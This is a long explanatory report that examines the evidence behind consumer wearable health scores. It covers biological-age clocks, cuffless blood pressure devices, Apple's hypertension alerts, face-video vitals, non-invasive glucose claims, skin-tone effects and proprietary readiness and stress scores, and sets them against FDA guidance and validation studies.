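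People with larger age gaps were more likely to have chronic diseases and to be newly diagnosed with heart disease, high blood pressure, high cholesterol or diabetes. The effect was at least comparable to that of traditional risk factors such as high blood pressure. The size of the gap was also associated with smoking, exercise, sleep and pregnancy. Because pregnancy is temporary, its association with the gap suggests that the clock partly reflects the current state of the circulation and not just lasting wear.

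The European Society of Cardiology praises the study but points out that participants may not represent the public, that they reported their own diagnoses, and that follow-up was fairly short. *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* criticises Apple for releasing neither the model nor the data, without which outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

A mean absolute error of 2.43 years is small, but an individual's gap can still easily arise by chance. If errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of people have a gap of at least 3 years in either direction, and many of them must be ageing normally.

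A similar clock that outsiders can test did badly on new patients. Nie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed it with data from 212,231 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. An earlier preprint, *Artificial Intelligence-derived Photoplethysmography Age as a Digital Biomarker for Cardiovascular Health* (2025), suggested that people could get the measure from a smart wristband. When Brag applied the clock to surgical patients aged 18 to 92, it placed all of them between 38 and 67. Its average error was 11.5 years, hardly better than the 11.9 years from assigning everyone the average age. Anaesthesia and the drugs used in surgery alter the pulse wave, which made this a hard test, but the result shows that a very large training set does not guarantee accuracy in other people.

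A change of device may be less of a problem. NUS Medicine's *The wearable ring on your finger could help assess your cardiovascular health* describes a Singapore study in which a model estimated vascular age about as accurately from an Oura Ring as from a clinical fingertip sensor. The mean error was six to seven years with both devices.

Models trained on large wearable datasets can also predict diseases directly. The European Society of Cardiology describes a study of All of Us, an American research cohort, in which adding smartwatch data to medical records improved predictions for ten outcomes, including diabetes and high blood pressure. Disease predictions are easier to check than estimates of biological age. For example, blood tests can show whether a model was right to flag insulin resistance, in which the body responds poorly to insulin.

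### Four photos of one reporter

A clock must also give repeatable results before anyone can use it to track changes. In Business Insider's *The app will see you now* (2025), a reporter in their late thirties gave FaceAge four photos from the past year. It estimated their age at 27.9, 33.1, 36.8 and 38.2 years. The lowest estimate came from the darkest, blurriest photo, and the highest from one taken without make-up in the midday sun.

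The standard deviation of these four results is 4.6 years. With that much noise, two photos of an unchanged face could easily differ by 12 years. To detect a real change of two years, a user would need to average about 40 photos from before the change and 40 from after. Four photos give only a rough estimate of the noise. Their conditions also varied a lot, so someone who always used the same room and camera should see less noise. That would not make the estimated age correct, because the same lighting would make the face look younger or older in every photo.

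Pose also affects accuracy. Bárdos-Deák and colleagues found that the error of their front-view clock rose from 2.5 to 10.5 years as people turned their heads. The error averaged 9.2 years on everyday photos of famous people, which vary in both pose and lighting.

The public study portal for FaceAge invites visitors to return every day, calling this "perfect for tracking" the effects of sleep, stress and daily activities. Day-to-day changes in the result probably come mostly from differences between the photos. The portal also says its model was trained on nearly 750,000 photos, so visitors are apparently using a different version from the one in the 2025 study. Mass General Brigham's *FaceAge and the Next Frontier of Patient Care* says the team is working on a version trained on tens of millions of images and testing how cosmetic procedures and race affect the results. It adds that the team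 does not regard the tool as a stand-alone diagnostic.

### What supports the consumer scores

WHOOP Age adds up published risks for a user's habits and fitness instead of predicting calendar age, so it is not an ageing clock in the sense above. WHOOP is unusually open about the method. Lee and colleagues give the target for each input and specify details such as counting carrying a baby in a sling as strength training.

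Their validation is much weaker. They compared the score with a survey of about 45,000 members. Those who rated their health as poor had a WHOOP Age 4.2 years above their real age on average, and those who rated it as excellent were 4.6 years below. The comparison by medical condition was less tidy:

| Reported condition | Members | WHOOP Age minus real age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,410 | −2.4 years |
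| Cardiovascular disease only | 2,348 | −0.5 |
| Type 2 diabetes only | 199 | +2.4 |
| Two or more groups of conditions | 512 | +3.8 |

The cardiovascular group included people with heart failure, a past stroke or high blood pressure, yet their estimated biological age was on average slightly lower than their real age. Lee and colleagues suggest that these people have healthy habits despite their diagnoses. That is plausible, but it means a person with serious heart disease can get a reassuring result.

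WHOOP's *Healthspan Data Meets Longevity* says these results validate the score as "a meaningful metric". However, people who exercise and sleep well tend to feel healthier, so any score built from exercise and sleep would pass the survey test. Lee and colleagues did not follow members to see who fell ill or died, and they leave long-term validation to future research.

WHOOP's "Pace of Aging" projects the user's WHOOP Age six months ahead, assuming that the last 30 days of habits continue. If a WHOOP Age of 49.0 would fall to 48.7, the pace is −0.3 years ÷ 0.5 years = −0.6, which the app classes as "reversing". The negative number only means that the past month's data were better than the average for the past six months. *Smartwatch-Derived Biomarkers Signal Pace of Biological Aging* found that older adults who were ageing faster according to DunedinPACE, a measure based on chemical marks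 on DNA, tended to walk less and have higher resting heart rates. The paper also notes that DunedinPACE does not change substantially over days or weeks, and the researchers did not expect a week of watch data to measure ageing directly.

Oura's cardiovascular age is closer to Apple's clock. The ring records the pulse during rest and sleep, and an algorithm uses the shape of the wave and the user's demographic details to estimate how fast pressure waves travel through the arteries. Oura acknowledges on its *Cardiovascular Age* page that the ring does not measure this speed directly. In the company's white paper, *Beyond Heart Rate* (Ohukainen, Rantanen and colleagues, 2024), the estimate had a correlation of 0.83 with a standard clinical measurement in 99 healthy people.

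Age alone could produce much of that correlation. The white paper's reference values rise from 6.2 metres per second in people under 30 to 8.3 in people in their fifties, or about 0.07 a year. The ages of the 99 volunteers had a standard deviation of 16.6 years, and their measured speeds had one of 1.49. If speed rose with age at the reference rate, a formula containing only age would have a correlation of about

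0.07 × 16.6 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 0.78

A better test would compare people of the same age, but Ohukainen and colleagues do not report one. Oura's categories do at least avoid false precision by treating any estimate within five years of the user's real age as "aligned".

The white paper also badly overstates the danger of stiff arteries. One illustration shows 1 in 100 60-year-old men having a cardiovascular event at a wave speed of 10 metres per second, and 35 in 100 at 15 metres per second. The paper's stated assumption is that each additional metre per second raises relative risk by 7%, so an increase of five would raise the risk by 35%, from 1 in 100 to 1.35 in 100.

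Watches that offer a "fitness age" typically express VO2max as the age at which that value would be normal, which magnifies errors. Lee and colleagues say that VO2max falls by 10% to 12% per decade after the age of 30, or 4 to 5 units for someone whose VO2max starts at 40. A reading 6 units too low, the average error in the two Apple Watch studies, would add 12 to 15 years to a fitness age. The same error would add about 2.4 years to a WHOOP Age before its overlap correction. Although both are given in years, the two ages measure different things.

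Selfie age apps often have the least evidence behind them. In 2023, a tool from the biotech company Novos gave a 36-year-old reporter a face age of 39 and a wrinkle score of 82 out of 100, according to Business Insider's *I'm 36, but an AI test told me my 'face age' is* (2023). Developers can now use a general AI model instead of building their own. Ren, Shen and colleagues compared 34 models on 1,100 photos in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (2026). The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had an average error of 4.3 years when told only to estimate the person's age and reply with a number. That shows it can judge how old people look, but an app using it would still need its own evidence that looking older predicts illness, and could not rely on FaceAge's survival results.

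### From a population to "your body is 41"

There is good evidence that some clocks can rank groups of people by risk. Telling one person "your body is 41" is a further claim, and the number depends heavily on the comparison group. WHOOP compares users with people who meet health recommendations, and Lee and colleagues estimate that a typical 30-year-old American man would get a WHOOP Age of about 36, and a typical woman 37.5. If WHOOP compared users with average Americans instead, the 45-year-old man whose wristband put him at 49 might get a result of about 43 with no change in his body, assuming the difference is similar at his age.

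A single biological age also summarises organs that may be in very different condition. In *Sorting Science From Marketing in the Era of Data-Driven Biological Aging Clocks* (Congdon, 2026), Russell Bowler, a genome scientist at the Cleveland Clinic, says that a wearable's measure of cardiovascular fitness does not necessarily reflect brain health.

The claim that a habit has made someone two years younger is even harder to support. Lee and colleagues cite research in which each additional 1,000 daily steps went with a 23% lower risk of death. By WHOOP's formula, that is worth 10 × ln(0.77) ≈ −2.6 years before any correction. But illness makes people walk less, which explains part of the difference in deaths, so a healthy person who starts walking more can't expect the whole benefit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sources are observational and cannot prove cause, and they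 warn against using the score to predict life expectancy. WHOOP is less careful on its sales page, *Live better for longer*, where it tells users that a lower WHOOP Age means they are "extending your prime".

Walking more would lower the score even if it did nothing for the body, because steps are part of the formula. Make-up or cosmetic surgery could lower a face clock's result without affecting health.

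Some habits probably improve the underlying biology. Ohukainen and colleagues cite randomised trials in which aerobic exercise reduced arterial stiffness, and a study in which people training for their first marathon reduced the estimated age of their aortas by about four years. The researchers who ran these studies examined the arteries themselves, using MRI scans in the marathon study, whereas an app that infers an improvement from a training log does not.

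Defenders of these scores can reasonably argue that they don't have to be exact to be useful. A clock that ranks people by risk could help doctors decide whom to examine, and an age is easier to understand than a hazard ratio. Congdon reports that smokers were more motivated to quit after learning that their "lung age" was above their real age. Bowler thinks a poor cardiovascular fitness result might encourage him to exercise, but he finds a general biological age less helpful.

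Testing whether a score tracks the benefit of a habit would require a randomised trial. Researchers could assign some people to an exercise programme and others to their usual routine, then measure the score and something outside its formula, such as arterial stiffness in a clinic. If the score tracks the benefit, the people whose scores improve most should also show the largest improvement in their arteries. To justify claims about longer life, the trial would have to continue until enough participants had fallen ill or died, which could take many years and thousands of people.

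Testing the motivation claim needs a different comparison, in which both groups see their steps, sleep and heart-rate data but only one also sees an age score. If researchers compared users only with people who had no wearable, they could not tell whether any benefit came from the age score or the step counter.

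## Clinical accuracy studies: blood pressure, glucose and vital signs from face video

Blood pressure, unlike biological age, has an accepted reference standard. A nurse inflates an arm cuff until it squeezes the artery shut, then lets the air out while listening with a stethoscope. The cuff pressure when sounds return is the systolic pressure, the peak of each heartbeat, and the pressure when they fade is the diastolic pressure, the low point between beats. Both are measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A home cuff gets similar numbers from vibrations in the cuff.

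A watch or ring without a cuff doesn't press on the artery, so it has to infer blood pressure from the pulse. Errors can cause harm because people act on the readings. FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices Measuring Blood Pressure* lists inappropriate medication changes and delays in seeking treatment among the risks.

### From a pulse wave to a pressure

Higher blood pressure stretches the artery wall tighter, which makes the pulse travel faster. A pulse wave takes 63 milliseconds to cover half a metre at 8 metres per second, and 56 milliseconds at 9 metres per second. A device can detect this difference by timing each beat twice, but this usually requires a continuous ECG, according to *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation* (2021). Many watches and rings instead use a single optical sensor and estimate pressure from the shape of the pulse wave.

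Stiff arteries also make the pulse wave travel faster at any given pressure. A man of 65 with a systolic pressure of 120 could have the same wave speed as a man of 30 with 150. *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram* (2024) lists heart rate, blood thickness and vessel stiffness among the factors that affect blood pressure. The optical signal captures heart rate well but may miss the other two.

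The usual solution is calibration, in which the user takes a few cuff readings and the software adjusts its formula to fit that person. Samsung's app requires two or three readings at the start and a new calibration every 28 days, according to *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring* (2026). The output is often a change from the calibration value, so an inaccurate cuff or poor technique during calibration affects every later reading, as Cohen and Brady (2025) point out in *Top Things to Know*, a summary of an American Heart Association statement.

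Posture also matters, because raising the wrist by 10 centimetres lowers the pressure in its arteries by about 8 mmHg even though the pressure at the heart is the same.

### Scoring well by repeating the cuff

A calibrated device could ignore its sensor, return the calibration value every time and still look accurate. In an invented example, people's usual systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and each person's resting pressure varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5. An app that repeated one cuff reading for ever would have no average error. Its errors would have a standard deviation of

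√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 mmHg

and its readings would have a correlation of 0.9 with later cuff readings. The usual accuracy criterion allows a standard deviation of up to 8, so the app would meet it.

Some studies check for this. *Method-comparison study between a watch-like sensor and a cuff-based device* (2023) compared the sensor's estimates with a "baseline case" that repeated the calibration value for 24 hours. The researchers expected the baseline to do worst at night, because blood pressure normally falls during sleep and the calibration came from daytime readings. *Photoplethysmography-Based Blood Pressure Monitoring Could Improve Patient Outcome during Anesthesia Induction* (2022) ran a similar check by carrying the latest cuff reading forward until the next one. It excluded the moments of recalibration from the comparison, since the error there is zero by construction.

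### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*, recommends up to three tests for devices whose makers seek clearance to measure blood pressure, and all three for devices calibrated with a cuff.

| Test | What it checks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Accuracy soon after set-up | Seated, resting readings |
| Stability | Accuracy until the next calibration is due | For a 28-day device, tests around day 14 and on day 28 |
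| Change | Accuracy after pressure has risen or fallen | At least 30% of readings after large rises and 30% after large falls |

A large change in blood pressure means at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic. In each test, the average error should be within 5 mmHg and the standard deviation below 8 mmHg. A second criterion sets the permitted standard deviation according to the average error. The FDA also recommends evaluating each test separately, so that a good result in the static test doesn't obscure a bad one in the change test.

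The app that repeats its calibration reading would fail the change test, because at least 30% of its readings would be 15 mmHg too low and another 30% would be 15 mmHg too high. Its average error could still be zero, but the standard deviation would be at least √(0.6 × 15²) ≈ 11.6 mmHg, well above the limit.

A device can pass and still give imprecise readings for an individual. If it has no bias and a standard deviation just under 8 mmHg, its limits of agreement would be about ±15 mmHg, so someone with a true systolic pressure of 135 mmHg could get readings anywhere from 120 to 150 mmHg.

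The FDA's draft guidance recommends at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, and typically another 85 for each special group the device is meant for, such as people over 50 or with irregular heart rhythms. The draft is not binding, and companies can propose other methods, but it addresses a weakness in earlier evidence. *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results* (2024) notes that companies were selling cuffless devices as "validated" under protocols that were written for cuffs and test people at rest over a short period.

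Researchers also disagree about how much laboratory tests can show. The international standards body ISO is drafting a standard for cuffless monitors, and the American Heart Association's experts expect it to leave out sleep and responses to drugs. In *Letter to the Editor*, Alpert, Sola and Friedman reply that four decades of laboratory protocols have produced tens of millions of useful monitors. Sola works for Aktiia, which makes a cuffless bracelet, and Friedman discloses a link to the company. The protocols' record is mostly with cuffs, though. A cuff presses on the artery at home just as it does in the laboratory, whereas a cuffless estimate depends on signals that movement and posture can change without any change in blood pressure.

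The newest products are designed to work without calibration. *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, October 2026) reported the clearance of a ring from Happy Health, which had tested it in 85 patients against an arterial line, a pressure sensor connected to a tube inside the artery. This is a strong reference, but doctors normally use arterial lines in operating theatres and intensive care, so the trial provides little evidence of the ring's accuracy in people walking around at home. The $399 Signal Ring, also calibration-free, had neither clearance nor published clinical results in July, according to *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise* (Vargas, 2026).

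### Cuffless devices in daily life

Aktiia's bracelet, now also sold as Hilo, has had more independent testing than most. In *Validation of a popular consumer-grade cuffless blood pressure device* (Orini, 2025), 31 people wore it for 24 hours alongside a medical monitor with an automatic cuff. The limits of agreement for systolic pressure were about ±30 mmHg, and correlations were between 0.20 and 0.42. The bracelet identified about half of the people with high average pressure and correctly ruled out high pressure in about 80% of the others. It also underestimated the fall in pressure at night.

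The bracelet takes readings only at rest, while the medical monitor inflates its cuff at set times whatever the wearer is doing. This could explain some of the disagreement, but Orini found that agreement did not improve when the comparison was limited to readings taken within 10 minutes of each other and at similar heart rates.

Supporters of the bracelet argue that its averages matter more than single readings. *Aktiia cuffless blood pressure monitor yields equivalent daytime blood pressure measurements* (2023) compared a week of bracelet readings with 24 hours of cuff readings and found no significant bias in daytime averages. The paper concluded that the bracelet could safely replace the cuff monitor, which seems too strong because only about 85% of the averages agreed to within 15 mmHg.

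Averaging removes random error but leaves any error that is consistent for one person. *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* (2025) covers 25 patients who used both the bracelet and a home cuff for at least a week. The bracelet's systolic averages were 4.9 mmHg higher than the cuff's, with a standard deviation of 11.3, which implies limits of agreement from about −17 to +27. The group averaged 132.5 on the bracelet and 127.6 on the cuff. American guidelines define high blood pressure at home as 130 or above, so who appears to need treatment could easily depend on the device.

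Night-time readings would be the best reason to go without a cuff, because an inflating cuff can wake people up. Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* that the European Society of Hypertension's main test for automatic wearables compares waking and sleeping pressure. The cuff is an unreliable reference here too. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* (2026) states that only half of patients show the same night-time pattern when they repeat the cuff test. In a 12-week cardiac rehabilitation study described in *Continuous assessment and research on enhanced blood pressure control* (2026), the bracelet's values were comparable to the cuff monitor's despite systematic differences at night.

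Results for one brand do not apply to another. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*, a 2026 review, found that studies differed in how they calibrated devices and in which reference and standard they used.

WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights gives an estimate each morning, and in June 2026 the FDA allowed the company to market it as a wellness tool. According to WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights*, the company developed the model with data from over 11,000 users and 32,000 sleep sessions, comparing its estimates with cuff readings taken soon after waking. The model uses the pulse wave during sleep, heart rate, recovery metrics and demographic factors. WHOOP says the results are accurate and that it validated them against clinical readings, but there appears to be no published study with error figures.

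WHOOP asks for only one cuff calibration, at set-up, so even a study with a large sample would need to test how accurate the estimates are months later. It would also need to compare them with estimates from a formula that uses only the user's calibration reading, age, sex and weight. If WHOOP did no better than that formula, the nightly pulse data would not be improving its estimates.

The 2025 American guideline advises against relying on cuffless devices, including smartwatches, until they are more precise and reliable, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*.

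### Apple's alert

Apple's hypertension feature alerts wearers to possible hypertension without showing a blood pressure reading. According to Apple (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer sits still. One model, trained on unlabelled recordings, reduces each recording to a set of features. Other models, trained on data from people who had also used home cuffs, turn those features into a risk score. The watch averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days and sends an alert if the average is above a threshold.

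In the validation study, adults with no diagnosis of hypertension wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day. Apple enrolled 2,229 people and had enough usable data for 1,863.

| 30-day average from the cuff | People | Alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 4.7% |
| Elevated, but below hypertension | 308 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (from 130/80) | 304 | 29.6% |
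| Stage 2 hypertension (from 135/85) | 281 | 53.7% |

Apple's hypertension alerts had an overall sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. Apple says they notify "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which somewhat overstates the sensitivity. But people with more severe hypertension were more likely to be alerted, and about half of the false alerts went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but not hypertensive.

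Apple set its alert threshold to keep false alarms low. A looser threshold might catch 60% of hypertension cases but also alert 20% of people without the condition. In a group where 14% had hypertension, two-thirds of all alerts would be false.

Cohen and colleagues applied Apple's figures to US survey data in a 2026 analysis in the medical journal *JAMA*. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) reports that undiagnosed hypertension affects 14% of eligible adults under 30 and 45% of those aged 60 or over. For 1,000 people in each group, Apple's sensitivity and specificity give these results:

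| | Under 30 (14%) | 60 and over (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, alert | 58 | 185 |
| No hypertension, alert | 66 | 42 |
| Hypertension, no alert | 82 | 265 |
| No hypertension, no alert | 794 | 508 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 81% |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 66% |

The negative predictive value is the share of people without an alert who don't have the condition. With the same watch, an alert is more likely to be correct for an older person, and the absence of an alert is more likely to be correct for a younger one. But even among people under 30, not getting an alert only lowers the chance of hypertension from 14% to about 9%. Among people over 60, it lowers the chance from 45% to 34%.

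Among all eligible adults, about 69% of those who get an alert have hypertension and about 79% of those who get no alert don't have it, according to MedTech Dive. Those figures imply that about 29 in every 100 eligible adults have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would alert 12 of them and miss 17.

These predictive values are approximate. Cohen and colleagues had to rely on Apple's accuracy figures, and they applied one sensitivity to everyone, although Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60. Apple's study also covered a single 30-day period, while in normal use the watch starts a new evaluation every month. Over a year, it should detect more cases and send more false alerts, unless each evaluation flags the same people.

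People who get an alert can easily check it with a cuff, but researchers quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* are concerned that not getting one could discourage people from being screened. In Duke University's *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?*, Jessilyn Dunn makes a similar point about wearables generally, saying that anecdotally, people often check an abnormal reading on a cleared device but accept a normal one. Apple tells users during set-up that the feature will not notify everyone with hypertension. Guidelines still recommend a cuff measurement every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors.

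### Blood pressure by phone camera

Instant Blood Pressure, an early phone app, is the best-known example of false reassurance. Users placed a finger over the camera and held the phone against their chest. In 2016, Plante and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared the app with a validated cuff monitor in 85 people. The app missed nearly four out of five people whose pressure was high (a sensitivity of 22%). It read too low for people with high pressure and too high for those with low pressure, a bias towards the average that also affects fitness estimates. The Federal Trade Commission later brought a case against the app's maker.

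Newer apps apply remote PPG to a video of the face. The method is well suited to counting heartbeats, because a 30-second video contains about 35 of them and missing one changes the rate by only 2 beats a minute. The FDA has a device category for software that estimates pulse and breathing rates from video, and has cleared products from Oxehealth (FDA, 2025), PanopticAI (Innolitics, *PanopticAI Vital Signs (1.6.1-22)*, 2026) and Presage Technologies (FDA, 2026). Presage's software uses an ordinary phone or tablet camera, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Presage gains FDA clearance for contactless vital signs monitoring*. Under the category's definition, reproduced in Innolitics' *SmartSpectra Vital Signs Monitor 1.0* (2026), such software is not intended to direct therapy by itself.

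Blood pressure is outside that category and is much harder to measure from video. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures a frame every 33 milliseconds, but the two wave speeds in the earlier example produced a timing difference of only 7 milliseconds. Software can estimate what happened between frames, but it needs a clean signal, and head movement or a flickering lamp can easily obscure the pulse.

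The Anura app from NuraLogix, a Canadian company, estimates blood pressure and disease risk from a selfie video. Noom, a weight-loss company, has a similar feature called Face Scan. In the best-known study behind NuraLogix's method, from 2019, Hong Luo, Kang Lee (a co-founder of the company) and colleagues tested it on 1,328 adults. They reported an average systolic error of 0.4 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 7.3 mmHg, and about 95% accuracy.

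All of the participants had normal blood pressure, which makes these figures much less impressive. Suppose the group had an average systolic pressure of 115 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10. An app that reported 115 for everyone would have a mean absolute error of about 8 mmHg, or 7%, and could claim 93% accuracy. The model may have done somewhat better, but a study without hypertensive participants cannot show whether it detects hypertension. Cohen and Brady's 2025 summary still describes the accuracy of cuffless devices in general as uncertain.

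Disease-risk scores need a similar check. Age, sex and weight already predict much of a person's risk of diabetes or heart disease, so an app that asks for them can give a sensible score without using the video. Researchers could apply the test that Asadi and colleagues suggest for image models, by running the app with and without the video and comparing how well each version predicts who has the disease. A clearance for pulse rate would not show whether the video improves the risk score, even if the same app displayed both results.

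### Glucose without a needle

People with diabetes can measure glucose with a drop of blood or with a continuous monitor, which has a thin sensor under the skin. A watch can display the monitor's readings, but in February 2024 the FDA warned against watches and rings that claim to measure glucose without piercing the skin. It had not authorised any watch or ring to measure glucose on its own.

Inaccurate glucose readings are most dangerous for people who take insulin. Suppose a woman's glucose is 100 mg/dL, her watch shows 160, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by about 50. If she takes 1.2 units to bring the reading down to 100, her actual glucose could fall to about 40, well below 54, the level at which doctors consider low glucose serious. Low glucose can cause confusion, coma and death, and the FDA warned that this could happen within hours of a wrong dose.

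Glucose is also hard to detect optically because it absorbs near-infrared light only weakly, and water in the skin absorbs much of the same light. A device could still seem accurate in healthy people by showing about 95 mg/dL all day, since their glucose stays within a narrow range between meals. A fair test would resemble the FDA's change test for blood pressure. Researchers would give volunteers a sugary drink and check whether the device follows the rise and fall in their blood glucose. For diabetic users, the test would have to include dangerously low and high levels.

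The FDA's January 2026 wellness policy includes blood glucose among the quantities that a non-invasive sensor may estimate solely for wellness, according to National Law Review. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* lists the conditions, which rule out clinical claims, treatment thresholds and prompts for medical management. If the numbers look like clinical values, the company should have testing or peer-reviewed literature to support them. Meeting these conditions does not make a wellness estimate safe for choosing an insulin dose, but a user with diabetes may not realise this if the watch shows a familiar number in mg/dL.

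### Skin tone

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light, so an optical sensor receives a weaker signal from darker skin. The best-known evidence of harm comes from pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that when oximeters showed acceptable oxygen levels, 11.7% of Black patients had dangerously low oxygen, compared with 3.6% of white patients.

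Heart-rate accuracy seems less vulnerable to differences in skin tone, because measuring heart rate only requires detecting beats. In 2020, Bent, Dunn and colleagues tested several wearables on 53 people and found no significant difference in heart-rate accuracy between skin tones. Blood pressure estimates depend on finer details of the pulse wave, so that result may not apply to them.

Apple reports no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone in its hypertension alerts after adjusting for age, weight and other factors. But people with the two darkest skin types made up only 12.2% of those analysed, or about 227. If 31% of them had hypertension, as in the whole group, the sensitivity estimate for these skin types would be based on about 70 people and have a margin of error of roughly ±12 percentage points.

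Missing data may also matter. People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those Apple enrolled, which implies that about a third of them are missing from the analysis, compared with about 14% of everyone else. Apple does not say how much of the missing data was due to the watch and how much to missed cuff readings. The table may also contain mistakes, because its percentages imply that Apple analysed more women than it enrolled.

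The FDA's draft guidance recommends that blood pressure studies include at least 25% of participants from each of three bands of the ten-tone Monk skin tone scale. In a study of 85 people, that means at least 22 per band. A standard deviation of 7 mmHg measured in 22 people is compatible with a true value between about 5 and 10, so a device could exceed the 8 mmHg limit in one band without this being detected. The FDA acknowledges that companies may need larger samples to show that skin tone does not affect accuracy.

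## Tests of products as sold: undisclosed formulas and AI health coaches

A laboratory study usually tests one number from one device, but customers get a sensor, an undisclosed formula and increasingly a chatbot that explains the results, perhaps for a monthly fee. An audit examines the whole product, including its advertising. The auditor compares the company's claims with the evidence it discloses, then checks what an ordinary customer receives. The comparison of five testosterone apps was a small audit, and it found no published test of any of them. An audit can find a score that nobody outside the company can check, or a promise that the company withdraws in the small print, but it cannot measure a sensor's error.

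### Counting the evidence

*The Representation of Different Populations in Studies Assessing the Validity* reviews 186 studies, published between 2015 and 2025, of measurements that wearables make with light. The studies covered 129 models from 33 brands. Half had 30 participants or fewer, and most tested the easiest measurement.

| Measurement | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | 160 | 6,461 |
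| Blood oxygen | 25 | 2,053 |
| Heart rate variability | 19 | 887 |
| Blood pressure | 7 | 326 |
| Breathing rate | 5 | 329 |

A company could call a watch "validated" when researchers have tested only its pulse rate readings. The blood pressure studies averaged 47 people, about half the number the FDA's draft guidance recommends for testing a single cuffless device.

The count also depends on what qualifies as validation. *Stress in action wearables database* (2025), a public catalogue of devices for stress research, accepts a study only if it used a reference device of proven accuracy. A study showing only that two wristbands agree would not qualify, because both could be wrong.

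Few audits of health apps have a protocol, a plan of what to check and how. *A scoping review of the reporting quality of reviews* found 171 audits covering 11,421 apps, and only 11% of the audits had one. Without a protocol, auditors can choose their criteria after seeing the apps.

Two audits may have reached different results because they used different criteria. *Evaluating the Quality, Content Accuracy, and User Suitability* examined nine pregnancy apps and found no scientific publications associated with any of them, although seven had user ratings of 4.2 stars or more. *Evaluation of Mobile Intermittent Fasting Applications in Chinese App Stores* reported that peer-reviewed research supported 23 of 35 fasting apps. The second audit took its information from store descriptions, the apps themselves and developers' statements. It also counted research supporting an app's content, such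 as studies of fasting, which does not show that the app itself works. MARKABLE's hormonal face scan might also meet that standard, since its website lists papers on oestrogen and skin.

Apps with good content can also lack good evidence. *Experts' Needs Assessment and Evaluation of Mobile Apps* assessed apps for children of parents with mental illness. Most did reasonably well on the quality of their information, but the evaluators found enough scientific evidence for only two, Calm and Smiling Mind.

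### Readiness and recovery scores

In 2025, ten large wearable makers offered 14 composite scores for measures such as readiness, recovery and strain. Twelve scores used heart rate variability, 11 used resting heart rate, ten used physical activity and ten used sleep duration. None of the companies published its full formula, and few offered evidence that the composite score was valid. Polar concedes in its white paper on its recovery score that recovery has no gold-standard measurement.

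These scores aren't interchangeable, even though their names and scales are similar. A score of 70 is "high" on Fitbit's readiness scale, green on WHOOP's recovery scale and "good" on Oura's, but only "moderate" on Garmin's. The inputs also differ. Garmin averages heart rate variability over the whole night, while Polar uses a four-hour window that starts half an hour after the wearer falls asleep.

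An invented score shows how much the hidden weights matter. Suppose a woman usually has a heart rate variability of 50 milliseconds, a resting heart rate of 60 beats a minute and seven hours of sleep. Each signal earns 50 points at its usual level. It gains 20 points for every rise of 10 milliseconds in variability, drop of 3 beats a minute in heart rate or extra hour of sleep, and loses 20 points for the same change in the other direction.

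| | Variability | Resting heart rate | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 ms: 70 points | 57: 70 points | 5 hours: 10 points |
| Tuesday | 40 ms: 30 points | 60: 50 points | 8 hours: 70 points |

The app then takes a weighted average:

| Weights (variability, heart rate, sleep) | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 58 | 42 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 34 | 58 |

With the first set of weights, she should train on Monday and rest on Tuesday, but with the last set she should do the opposite, even though nothing about her body or the sensor has changed.

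Either set of weights is defensible. Poor sleep tends to lower heart rate variability, so a formula that penalises both may count the same bad night twice. If her variability is normal after five hours of sleep, her body may have coped, but she may still be slow and inattentive at work. Researchers could look for the weights that best predict performance the next day, though these may differ between a sprint and a long drive.

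Outsiders can partly reconstruct a formula by recording a score alongside its inputs. *Recovery and Readiness Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* (2025) did this for a readiness score with a general model whose typical error was about 3.5 points. Sleep contributed most, followed by physical activity and resting heart rate. This method shows which inputs affect the score, but not whether they should affect it. A software update could make the reconstruction obsolete, a problem that *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (2026) raises for validation studies in general.

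### Stress scores and felt stress

Users can compare a stress score with how they feel, and the two often differ. In a 2025 study of Dutch police officers that included Garmin's "Body Battery", some officers felt highly stressed when their device showed otherwise, and for others it was the reverse. Many found the scores hard to interpret.

A 2023 study of elite swimmers compared WHOOP's recovery score with questionnaires on stress and recovery. Swimmers with lower heart rate variability reported more stress, with a correlation of −0.46. The recovery score relies heavily on heart rate variability, but the score had no significant correlation with reported stress or recovery in either sex. Judging by the published statistics, the study included only about 10 men and 13 women. In groups that small, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.63 for the men or 0.55 for the women to be significant, so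 the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

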